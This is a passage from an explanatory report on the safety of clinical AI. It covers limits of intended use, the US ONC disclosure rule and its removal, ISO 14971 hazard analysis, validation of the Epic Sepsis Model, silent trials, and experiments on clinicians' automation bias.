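A maker finds most of the limits by comparing the patients and conditions in its tests with those it wants to cover. Suppose the wrist company tested its software on 2,400 X-rays from three hospitals. The patients were aged 18 to 84, the hospitals used two makes of detector, and the company left out wrists with casts or metal plates. No image showed a scaphoid fracture. Most of the exclusions in the precise statement follow from what this test did not cover.

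The upper age limit depends on how many fractures in older patients the data included. Suppose there were 30 patients over 80 with a fracture and the software found all 30. That is still too few cases to rule out frequent misses. When a test produces no misses in *n* cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 10% for 30 cases. To show a miss rate below about 1%, the company would need some 300 fractures in this age group without a single miss. It can either collect those cases or set the upper age limit at 80.

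MHRA works through a harder case, also hypothetical. A maker has software that helps general practitioners (GPs) look for gall bladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. Its data came from one specialist centre, where specialist radiographers used one type of scanner. More than 80% of the patients were women, and ages ranged from 43 to 79. Nobody had tested whether GPs could use the software or whether it worked with the scanners common in GP practices. The maker changes the age range to 45 to 75, runs a clinical investigation with GPs, and obtains authorisation after a two-year delay. It plans a further study to extend use to younger adults.

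The maker could solve the age problem by changing a sentence, but excluding GPs would have left the product without its intended users, so that gap required a study. The example does not cover what the maker did about the shortage of men. A hospital considering such a product should ask for separate results in men, since the new age range does not address that shortage.

The intended use should also limit the sites where a tool may be used, even if their patients look similar, because a positive result is more likely to be wrong where the disease is rare. The retinopathy software has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 88%. In a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have early retinopathy, it correctly flags 194 people and wrongly flags 96, so about two in three flags are right. In a screening programme where only 50 of every 1,000 have it, the software correctly flags about 49 and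 wrongly flags 114, so about three in ten flags are right. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* warns that a threshold developed in a specialist centre may produce too many false alarms in primary care. The hospital's own evidence report should therefore record the threshold and the model version as well as the approved patients and exclusions.

An untested difference needs to become a limit only if it could plausibly affect the result. A metal plate could, because it can hide the bone behind it. The wrist company also did not test left-handed patients separately, but that need not be a limit because handedness does not change what a fracture looks like. The maker has to judge which differences matter, and it should write down its reasons so that a hospital can challenge them.

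### Limits on paper and limits in the software

A limit that appears only in the instructions depends on the user reading it, remembering it and noticing when it applies. Software can enforce some limits by checking its inputs, refusing unfamiliar data or restricting what it may do. Each of the wrist tool's limits needs a different method, and each method has gaps.

| Limit | How the software could enforce it | What could still go wrong |
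|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 80 | Read the date of birth in the image file | The file contains a wrong or provisional date |
| Front and side views | Refuse to run without both | The side view is at a poor angle |
| No casts or metal implants | Refuse images unlike those in the training data | An unusual image resembles ordinary ones closely enough to pass |
| Injury within seven days | Ask the user for the date | The user guesses |
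| No discharge because of a negative result | Show a warning beside the result | The user ignores it |

To detect unfamiliar images, the software usually reduces each image to a set of numbers, calculates how far they are from those of the training images, and gives no result if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is too strict, the software rejects many ordinary X-rays and staff may start to treat refusals as a nuisance, but a loose threshold lets unusual images through. The maker should therefore test the threshold with images from outside the limits, such as X-rays of children, and report how many the software rejects.

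For an agent, the most important limit is on what it can do. A maker can forbid particular actions, as with the rule described earlier against prescribing potassium to patients who already have too much. Alternatively, the maker can list the permitted actions and block everything else, as Utah's prescription pilot does with its list of drugs. Unlike a ban on particular actions, such a list also blocks dangerous actions that nobody foresaw, but it blocks harmless and useful ones too until someone adds them.

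Participants at an MHRA workshop in February 2026 favoured technical limits and considered disclaimers alone insufficient protection, according to the agency's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which does not state agency policy. They suggested restricting answers to predefined uses, switching off diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools, and telling users to seek professional advice when they enter something high-risk. The workshop dealt only with products built on large language models. These models can answer questions far outside the maker's intended use, and a written limit does not stop users from asking such questions or the software from answering them.

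There is still a good case for limits that a clinician can set aside. A doctor may have sound reasons to consult the wrist tool for a patient of 81, and a rigid age check would block this whatever the reasons. Written limits can also cover facts that never reach the software, such as a patient's earlier injury at another hospital. Enforced limits may also lead staff to assume that the software is suitable for any patient it accepts. If the software checks only age and accepts a patient with a cast, a doctor may conclude that the cast does not matter.

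The choice should depend on the possible harm, the quality of the data and who the user is. The maker should enforce the limit where a breach could seriously injure someone and the software has reliable data. A warning and a recorded reason for going ahead may be enough where the clinician has more information than the software. Patients who use a system on their own need more enforcement because, as the workshop's participants pointed out, they may not recognise that a product is working outside its purpose. The limit should always appear in writing as well, or staff will not understand a refusal.

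### Labels for clinicians and the US disclosure rule

Clinicians need a summary of the limits that is shorter than the full instructions. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed the "Model Facts" label, a one-page summary for front-line staff. Their example, for a sepsis model, stated what the model does, how well it performed, when to use its output and when not to. The label was voluntary and relied on developers being willing to publish unflattering facts about their models.

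A similar idea became a federal requirement in late 2023. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the US certification programme for health-record software, required developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supplied. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The attributes included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, and its validation. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than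 96% of US hospitals use certified software.

The disclosure duty applied from January 2025 and will end after less than two years. ONC published the HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

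ONC did not soften its plan for the AI disclosures in the same way. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that ONC kept the decision support criterion but removed its requirements on source attributes and risk management. Developers no longer have to display the attributes or keep them up to date. They also no longer have the federal duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

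Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. At the proposal stage, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

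The first reason is probably true, but it considers only one group of readers. A large majority of the public comments on the disclosures opposed removing them, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor software. The committee that approves a tool needs to know which hospitals supplied the training data, even if a nurse using it may never need to. The appeal to the FDA is also weak, since many decision-support tools fall outside device regulation.

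Makers of such tools may still have to produce much of this information, because the tools are exempt from device regulation only if clinicians can check the basis of each recommendation. A maker that relies on the exemption should therefore be able to give the hospital an account of how the tool works, but no certification body will check that it exists.

Hospitals can replace the lost rule with a contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. This is sound advice for a large hospital group, which can switch suppliers. A small rural hospital that depends on one supplier has less leverage, and would do better to buy jointly with others or copy the terms larger buyers have obtained.

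### How limits erode

Even well-chosen limits fail if clinicians stop following them. The most familiar example is off-label use, where a clinician uses a product for a purpose or patient outside its stated use. A doctor may reasonably try the wrist tool on a patient of 17. If the result is right, the next doctor may try it at 14, and within a year the department may be using it routinely on children. The screen may show no warning, because the software can mark a normal growth plate as a fracture just as neatly as it marks a real one.

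Makers also widen the scope of their products, often through small updates. MHRA calls this "function creep". A product starts with a clear purpose and gains features until the purpose is vague and the evidence no longer matches. Each function in a bundled product also needs its own evidence. If a maker combines a sepsis score and a cardiac arrest score into one product for sorting patients, good results for one do not support the other.

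Two products at the 2026 workshop show how hard it is to tell when an update has taken a product beyond its intended use. One is TORTUS, an ambient scribe that its maker has declared a device in the lowest risk class. Participants tried to define when such a tool begins to support diagnosis. This is difficult because a scribe also selects what is clinically relevant, which can influence a diagnosis without naming one. Deeper connections to patient records could make errors more severe.

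Numan, a digital healthcare provider, offers a health coach called Nu as a wellness tool and plans to have it explain users' blood test results. Participants thought Nu might become a medical device once it interpreted an individual's medical data. They also distinguished between "You have this disease", which would count as medical advice, and "You may have this disease", which would not. That distinction is unconvincing, since a frightened user could act on either sentence and a maker could easily switch between them. The participants also suggested judging a product by what it actually does and the risks it poses, a test that is much harder to evade.

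These changes get formal review only if the maker recognises them as changes. In the UK, if an approved body (an outside organisation that assesses the device) is involved, it must review any new intended purpose. According to the NHS guidance, a significant change in the balance of risk and benefit may also require reassessment. A maker that describes each update as a minor improvement may never trigger a review. Hospitals should therefore compare every set of release notes with the intended use they approved.

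A hospital can also breach a limit without changing the software or its users, for example by replacing its X-ray detectors with a model that the wrist company never tested. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists new devices, altered data feeds, shifts in the patient population and redesigned workflows among the changes that should trigger a reassessment proportionate to the risk. The people who buy detectors are unlikely to know about this limit, so the clinical owner of the software needs to hear about such purchases in advance.

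### Chatbots with no medical intended use

Limits of use are hardest to set for general-purpose chatbots because they have no statement of medical purpose to base them on. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* explains that in British law, as in EU law, whether a product has a medical purpose depends on the maker's claims. A company that sells a chatbot for everyday questions and makes no medical claims can therefore stay outside device law, even if the chatbot will discuss any disease and many people ask it about chest pain. Unlike the maker of a medical device with a narrow use, such as a wrist tool, the company does not have to define the patients, show how well the chatbot performs for them or monitor it for harm.

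Many participants in the MHRA's workshop wanted technical limits on medical tools, but they recognised that strict limits could drive users away. If a regulated app does not discuss blood tests, for example, a patient can paste the result into an unregulated chatbot instead. The participants therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients would rely on regulated sources.

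This would remove the unfair advantage, but it is difficult to do in practice. The workshop's example was a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day, which is usually lifestyle advice but which participants thought could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. A chatbot often has no information about whether the user is taking such medication. A filter strict enough to catch the second case would also block much harmless and useful information. A narrower rule, such as one against recommending a dose or telling someone that they need no urgent care, would be easier to test but would still miss some dangerous answers.

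Hospitals have more control over what their own staff do. If a doctor asks a public chatbot for a child's drug dose, the maker has supplied no limits for that use, so the hospital has to write them. It might let staff use an approved chatbot to simplify a patient leaflet if a clinician checks the text, but forbid its use for doses, diagnoses and discharge decisions. The hospital can block other chatbots on its network but not on a doctor's own phone, so the approved one has to be good enough at the permitted tasks that staff have little reason to use another.

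## Looking for unintended harm before release

Written limits cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. To search for others, makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management, which regulators in the EU and the US recognise. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A hazard leads to harm through a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to the hazard. If a sepsis score relies on yesterday's blood result, the outdated value is the hazard. The hazardous situation arises when a nurse trusts that score for a patient who is getting worse, and the harm is organ damage from late treatment. The maker can intervene at more than one point, for example by keeping old values out of the score or by showing the nurse how old they are.

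### Risk management under ISO 14971

The maker starts from the intended use and lists the hazards of normal use, of faults and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is any use that the maker did not intend but that predictable human behaviour can lead to. A nurse who skips her own sepsis check because no alert has appeared is misusing the software in this sense. The maker must still list this misuse even if the instructions forbid it.

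For each hazardous situation, the maker estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. Makers often split the probability into two parts:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Engineers can estimate P1 partly from software tests, but estimating P2 requires clinical knowledge, so doctors and nurses have to help. Before it has any results, the maker should decide which combinations of severity and probability it will accept. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept a risk because the product is finished.

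The standard sets an order of priority for reducing risk. Take the protocol that nearly gave a dialysis patient litres of fluid in Henderson:

1. A safer design removes the danger. The alert asks a clinician to examine the patient and never triggers a fluid order.
2. A protective measure leaves the danger in place but guards against it. The software blocks the order if the record mentions dialysis.
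3. Information and training come last. The manual warns against giving the standard volume to patients with kidney failure.

Warnings come last because they depend on people remembering them, as do limits that exist only in the manual. Requiring a doctor to click "confirm" before an order goes through protects the patient only if the doctor has checked the order.

Afterwards the maker estimates the remaining risk and checks whether its measures have created new hazards. If a risk is still above the limit, the maker must show that the medical benefit outweighs it, or change the product or its intended use. It must also judge all the remaining risks together, since risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable in combination. European law is stricter than the standard on one point, because the MDR requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance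 of benefit and risk, even when those risks are already within the maker's own limits.

### What the AI guidance adds

ISO 14971 applies to syringes as well as software, and it gives little guidance on models that learn from data. In June 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a supplement on applying the standard to machine learning. According to BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, the supplement covers training data, bias, explainability, transparency, autonomy, cybersecurity, model drift and continuous learning. The 2025 draft had annexes with examples of bias, hazards and questions about autonomy.

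Some of these topics change how a maker estimates probability. Drift can make an error rate measured this year too low for next year, and bias can make the overall rate much too low for some patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system's treatment recommendations on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases. A risk analysis based on the average would have missed this, although doctors are most likely to want advice in complex cases.

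The supplement does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. The maker of a tool that drafts discharge summaries must still follow device law if the tool is a device, but it has to work out for itself how to estimate the risk. That is difficult because errors in text vary so much in severity. Leaving out a patient's occupation and leaving out a blood thinner each count as one omission, so the number of omissions is a poor measure of the danger.

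### Finding errors of use

Many hazards come from how people use a device that is working as designed. The standard for finding them is IEC 62366-1, on usability engineering. The maker describes the users and their surroundings, identifies the tasks in which a mistake could cause harm, and watches representative users attempt them. The maker runs formative tests during development to improve the design, then a summative test to check whether people can use the finished product safely.

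*A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on a conventional pump. Twelve nurses, all experienced with infusion pumps and trained on this model, performed 12 tasks in a mock intensive care unit while observers watched through head-mounted cameras. The researchers also triggered two alarms without warning, one by putting a small air bubble into the line. They recorded 36 failures, nine near misses and 79 difficult operations. Thirteen failures occurred while nurses mounted the pump on its stand, and 18 while they set an infusion by drip rate or by volume and time. Some nurses did not understand the terms on the screen.

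The same nurses rated the pump as easy to use and thought they were unlikely to make programming errors. A maker that had only asked for their opinions would have missed most of these problems. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that five to eight participants find 80–90% of usability problems, but small tests often miss rare errors. A mistake that none of 12 nurses makes could still have a true rate above 20%.

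A usability test of a sepsis alert should include the situations most likely to mislead a nurse: a dialysis patient, a missing blood result, two alerts at once during a shift change. The observer should record both whether the nurse opens the alert and what she does for the patient.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Even a careful maker estimates probabilities from particular patients, and those estimates may not hold in another hospital. The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a supplier of health-record software, released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis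 occurred in 2,552 of the stays, by a definition that combined official surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes and clinical signs.

The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the septic patients (1,709). About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The alert was most likely to help septic patients who were flagged and whose antibiotics were delayed, but there were only 183 of them.

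Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from their suspicions.

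These results no longer apply to hospitals that have upgraded to the second version, which Epic released in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. In patients it correctly flagged, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

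The improvement is real, but local differences remain large. To catch 60% of septic patients, one site had to set its alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the higher threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. False alarms are also still common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. All four systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results may overstate how well it would work at a hospital that skips this step. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

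### The UK clinical safety case

If the same software carries different risks in different hospitals, the maker's risk analysis is not enough. The NHS in England has separate standards for the maker (DCB0129) and the organisation that deploys the system (DCB0160). They cover health IT systems in general, so an ambient scribe can fall under them even if it is not a medical device.

Both standards are based on a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Each party appoints a clinical safety officer, a qualified clinician trained in risk management, to oversee the work. Each party also keeps a hazard log of every known hazard, with its causes, controls and remaining risk, and sets out its argument in a safety case report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to keep a log that makes each hazard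 easy to follow from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps.

The hospital's own assessment starts with the maker's documents. For a sepsis alert, the maker can describe how often the score is wrong and what happens when a value is missing. Only the hospital can find out who receives the alert at three in the morning and whether that person is also looking after 20 other patients. A hospital that merely files the maker's safety case has not assessed these local hazards.

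The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies are still only required to "have regard to" these versions, which leaves some room to depart from them for good reason. However, NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on IT suppliers.

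NHS England acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address AI and ambient scribes. In 11 focus groups in 2025, makers, care providers and safety officers all wanted to keep the standards mandatory, but they criticised weak enforcement and gaps in how the standards cover AI and monitoring after release. A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Until new versions appear, hospitals have to add AI hazards such as drift to their logs on their own initiative.

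### Five hazards of a sepsis alert

The following extract from a hazard log is for an invented sepsis alert that resembles those in US hospitals.

| Hazard | Cause | Possible harm | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable score in the first hour | The blood count is not back yet | Late treatment | The screen shows "no score yet"; a nurse screens every new patient | The nurse misses the patient too |
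| Most alerts are false | The hospital copied its threshold from elsewhere; alerts repeat | Staff dismiss a true alert | The hospital sets the threshold from its own data; the software silences repeats for eight hours | Many alerts are still false; a patient may get worse during the silence |
| The alert leads to fluids for a patient with kidney failure | The protocol treats everyone alike | Fluid in the lungs | The alert prompts an examination, never an order, and shows dialysis status | A new patient's record may not mention dialysis |
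| Staff take silence as an all-clear | Foreseeable misuse, likelier on busy shifts | Late treatment | The software never shows "low risk"; routine checks continue | Automation bias may grow as staff get used to the alert |
| The score uses wrong values | The laboratory feed stops, or its units change after an update | Late or needless treatment | The software checks the age and range of each value and shows "not calculated" if one fails | A plausible value from another patient passes the check |

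The probability of the first hazard can be estimated from Wong and colleagues' figures. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 5.9% of visits involved sepsis, and in 30.1% of those the patient met the sepsis criteria within that hour with no blood count available. That is about 18 in every 1,000 visits. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the same calculation gives fewer than four in every 1,000.

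These patients depended on nurses before the hospital had any software, so not every case that nurses miss is the software's fault. The software adds risk only if nurses become less watchful because they expect an alert. Suppose they used to recognise nine in ten of these patients promptly and now recognise eight. At Michigan's rate, P1 is then about 1.8 in 1,000 visits. If one late diagnosis in 20 causes lasting harm, P2 is 0.05, and the software harms about nine patients in every 100,000 visits without making any wrong predictions. The assumed numbers could easily be off by a factor of three, but the hospital can use them to decide what to measure.

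The eight-hour silence creates a new hazard. Wong and colleagues found that it would substantially cut the number of alerts, but it does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. A safer rule might let a new alert through if the score rises sharply, though that would bring back some false alarms. The hospital should record this choice in the log, since staff may otherwise assume that a patient was stable for eight hours because there were no alerts.

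### Analysing the whole clinical process

A hazard log lists dangers one at a time, but some arise only when several ordinary steps interact. In our invented hospital, false alerts lead nurses to send more blood samples, which slows the laboratory. Blood counts then come back later, so more new patients go without a reliable score. Nobody has made a mistake and no component has failed, so the problem would probably not appear in a log organised by fault.

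Researchers at the University of York looked for such interactions in pumps that would adjust intravenous drugs in intensive care by themselves. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes four scenarios with increasing automation, which the researchers analysed using three methods. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method maps everything people do to complete a task, including what each activity needs from the others, to trace how normal variation in one could spread. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach breaks a task into small steps and identifies the credible errors at each. The third method, SMART, is an NHS Digital approach to modelling a care process and its hazards.

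An autonomous pump shows why it helps to look beyond the device. Suppose a nurse prepares the next syringe of a blood pressure drug when she expects the current one to run low. If the pump raises the dose on its own, the syringe empties early and the patient's pressure may fall before she returns. Even if the pump chose the correct dose, the hazard exists because the nurse plans her work around a rate that can now change without her.

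The York team recommended analysing hazards at the level of the clinical pathway and designing for handovers between clinicians and machines. Its guidance, *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, turns clinicians' concerns into requirements: staff must keep up the skills to take over, manual override must be possible, and the system should start in low-risk areas. The project studied scenarios, so its results cannot show how often an autonomous pump would cause harm. Such an analysis also depends on who takes part. If no night nurse does, it may describe only how the ward works by day.

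### Simulation

Simulation lets a team watch clinicians respond to dangerous advice without putting a patient at risk. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and 76 of the 228 they showed were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

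The doctors were asked whether they would stop the AI from giving each dose automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. For a risk analysis, the unsafe doses that would still have gone ahead matter most. There were about 13 of these out of 76 without senior help, and six even with it. Eye-tracking data from half the doctors showed that they looked longer at unsafe recommendations but did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often to find out what was wrong.

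Doctors on a real ward would probably catch fewer errors. The participants had no time pressure, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers asked about stopping the AI every time. A third of the advice was unsafe, whereas a doctor who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has less reason to suspect the next one. A hospital can make its own simulation harder by using subtler errors and interrupting the doctor, but it will still learn more about which errors people miss than about how often they would miss them in practice.

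### Silent trials

A silent trial is the opposite of a simulation, because the patients and data are real but no clinician responds to the output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. It was developed using images of 1,643 kidneys, and its AUC was 0.90 on the fifth of them held back for testing. From August to December 2020, the team ran it on new patients without telling the doctors treating them, and the AUC fell to 0.50, with the model labelling every kidney as obstructed.

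The team first suspected a difference in the patients, because the new infants were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC was at least 0.91. A hazard workshop was unlikely to list this difference in file format, and if the model had been live, its errors could have led to painful tests for healthy infants.

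The second trial also checked results by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code. The model found all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but with so few cases, its true miss rate in girls could still be more than a third. A hospital planning a silent trial should base the trial's length on the number of cases it needs in each important group. If 3% of visits involve sepsis, finding 100 septic patients takes more than 3,000 visits, and finding 100 who are also on dialysis may take years.

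A silent trial should test more than accuracy. Kwong and colleagues also measured how long a prediction took (under a minute) and asked families what they thought of AI in their child's care. This breadth is unusual. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that qualified. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was happening to the patient, and there was relatively little on how people would use the tool. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials have no formal guidelines. Melissa McCradden, one of the review's co-authors, would like the trials to become mandatory.

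Mandatory trials would be worthwhile for most new systems, but they are awkward when the new system replaces one already in use. The four health systems in the 2026 Epic study already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so they could not silence both versions to compare them. They switched to the new version and ran the old one silently. For a hospital with time to wait, it would have been more cautious to keep using the old version at first and run the new one silently.

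Running a trial silently also raises an ethical problem. If the hidden score suggests that a patient is developing sepsis and the staff have not noticed, the patient may die even though the research team had information that could have prevented it. The protocol should specify whether anyone reviews the scores live, and when that person must call the ward. Each call alerts staff and can affect the results, but a few exceptions do less damage than a ban on calls that researchers will feel obliged to break.

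### Matching ethics review to the stage of research

In the US, an institutional review board (IRB) decides whether research on people is ethically acceptable. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that the depth of this review should depend on how close an AI project is to affecting anyone. Training a model on old records mainly puts privacy at risk, whereas a model that influences treatment can injure a patient. Before development begins, the researchers must write what amounts to a statement of intended use, which the board can compare with later versions.

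The middle stage is the silent trial. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that such a study usually qualifies for faster review, but that the board must determine whether the software is a medical device. Before the system can influence care, the researchers must compare its results across patient groups and test it with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal.

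The staged approach is sensible because a single approval at the start would cover a model that may change several times before it reaches a patient. But there is little evidence that it protects people. Eto and colleagues report that more than 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework and that reviewers feel more confident. They criticise an earlier scheme for measuring reviewers' attitudes rather than whether people were better protected, and the same objection applies to their own framework. Some hospitals also classify the introduction of an AI tool as quality improvement, so an IRB may never review it, which would leave the hazard log as the only check for unintended harm before release.

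### What no test before release can find

Some harms are too rare for any affordable test to detect. A failure that never occurs in a silent trial of 3,000 patients could still affect one patient in 1,000, so a system that handles a million patients a year could harm hundreds of them.

Other harms develop only after the test. Nurses may stop doing their own sepsis checks after a year of mostly helpful alerts, and young doctors may never learn to manage without the alerts. Laboratories change their equipment, and makers update their models. A team can list these possibilities in advance but cannot measure them in a four-month trial.

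A silent trial can show that a score is accurate, but clinicians do not act on the score during the trial, so its effect on patients' health also remains unknown. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but made outcomes worse in practice. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a way to study a model's behaviour, and recommends prospective trials, ideally randomised, to find out whether patients benefit. Even the large 2026 study of Epic's model did not examine whether using the model reduced deaths.

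Errors can also become harder to recognise once a system is in use. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record may show a false alarm. Wong and colleagues note that alerts may also prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that their definition of sepsis relies on, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. A hospital can limit the harm from any errors that remain undetected by releasing the system in stages, starting with a few patients.

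## Designing human review that catches errors

A clinician who checks the output is the usual safeguard against clinical AI errors that testing before release missed. Experiments with deliberately wrong outputs show that clinicians miss many errors, even with decades of experience or special training in AI. The share they miss depends partly on factors that makers and hospitals control, such as what the reviewer sees first and how many outputs each person checks.

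### Radiologists given wrong AI readings

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medical AI was reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

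| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the AI rating was right | Images rated correctly when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures probably overstate the problem in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of such experiments, points out that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

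An AI system can also mislead reviewers by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its cases contained an unusual number of AI errors, but it supports a concern in the sepsis hazard log that staff take the absence of an alert as an all-clear.

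### Physicians given flawed advice by a language model

Advice from a language model is harder to check than a mark on an image, because the reviewer has to work through the diagnosis again. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

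Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. A 20-hour course was not enough to prevent this loss, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced it.

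Clinicians can also reject correct advice. Sánchez discusses a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this. The doctors in the intensive care simulation did reject some safe recommendations. A review process that only makes clinicians more suspicious may therefore cause harm as well as prevent it.

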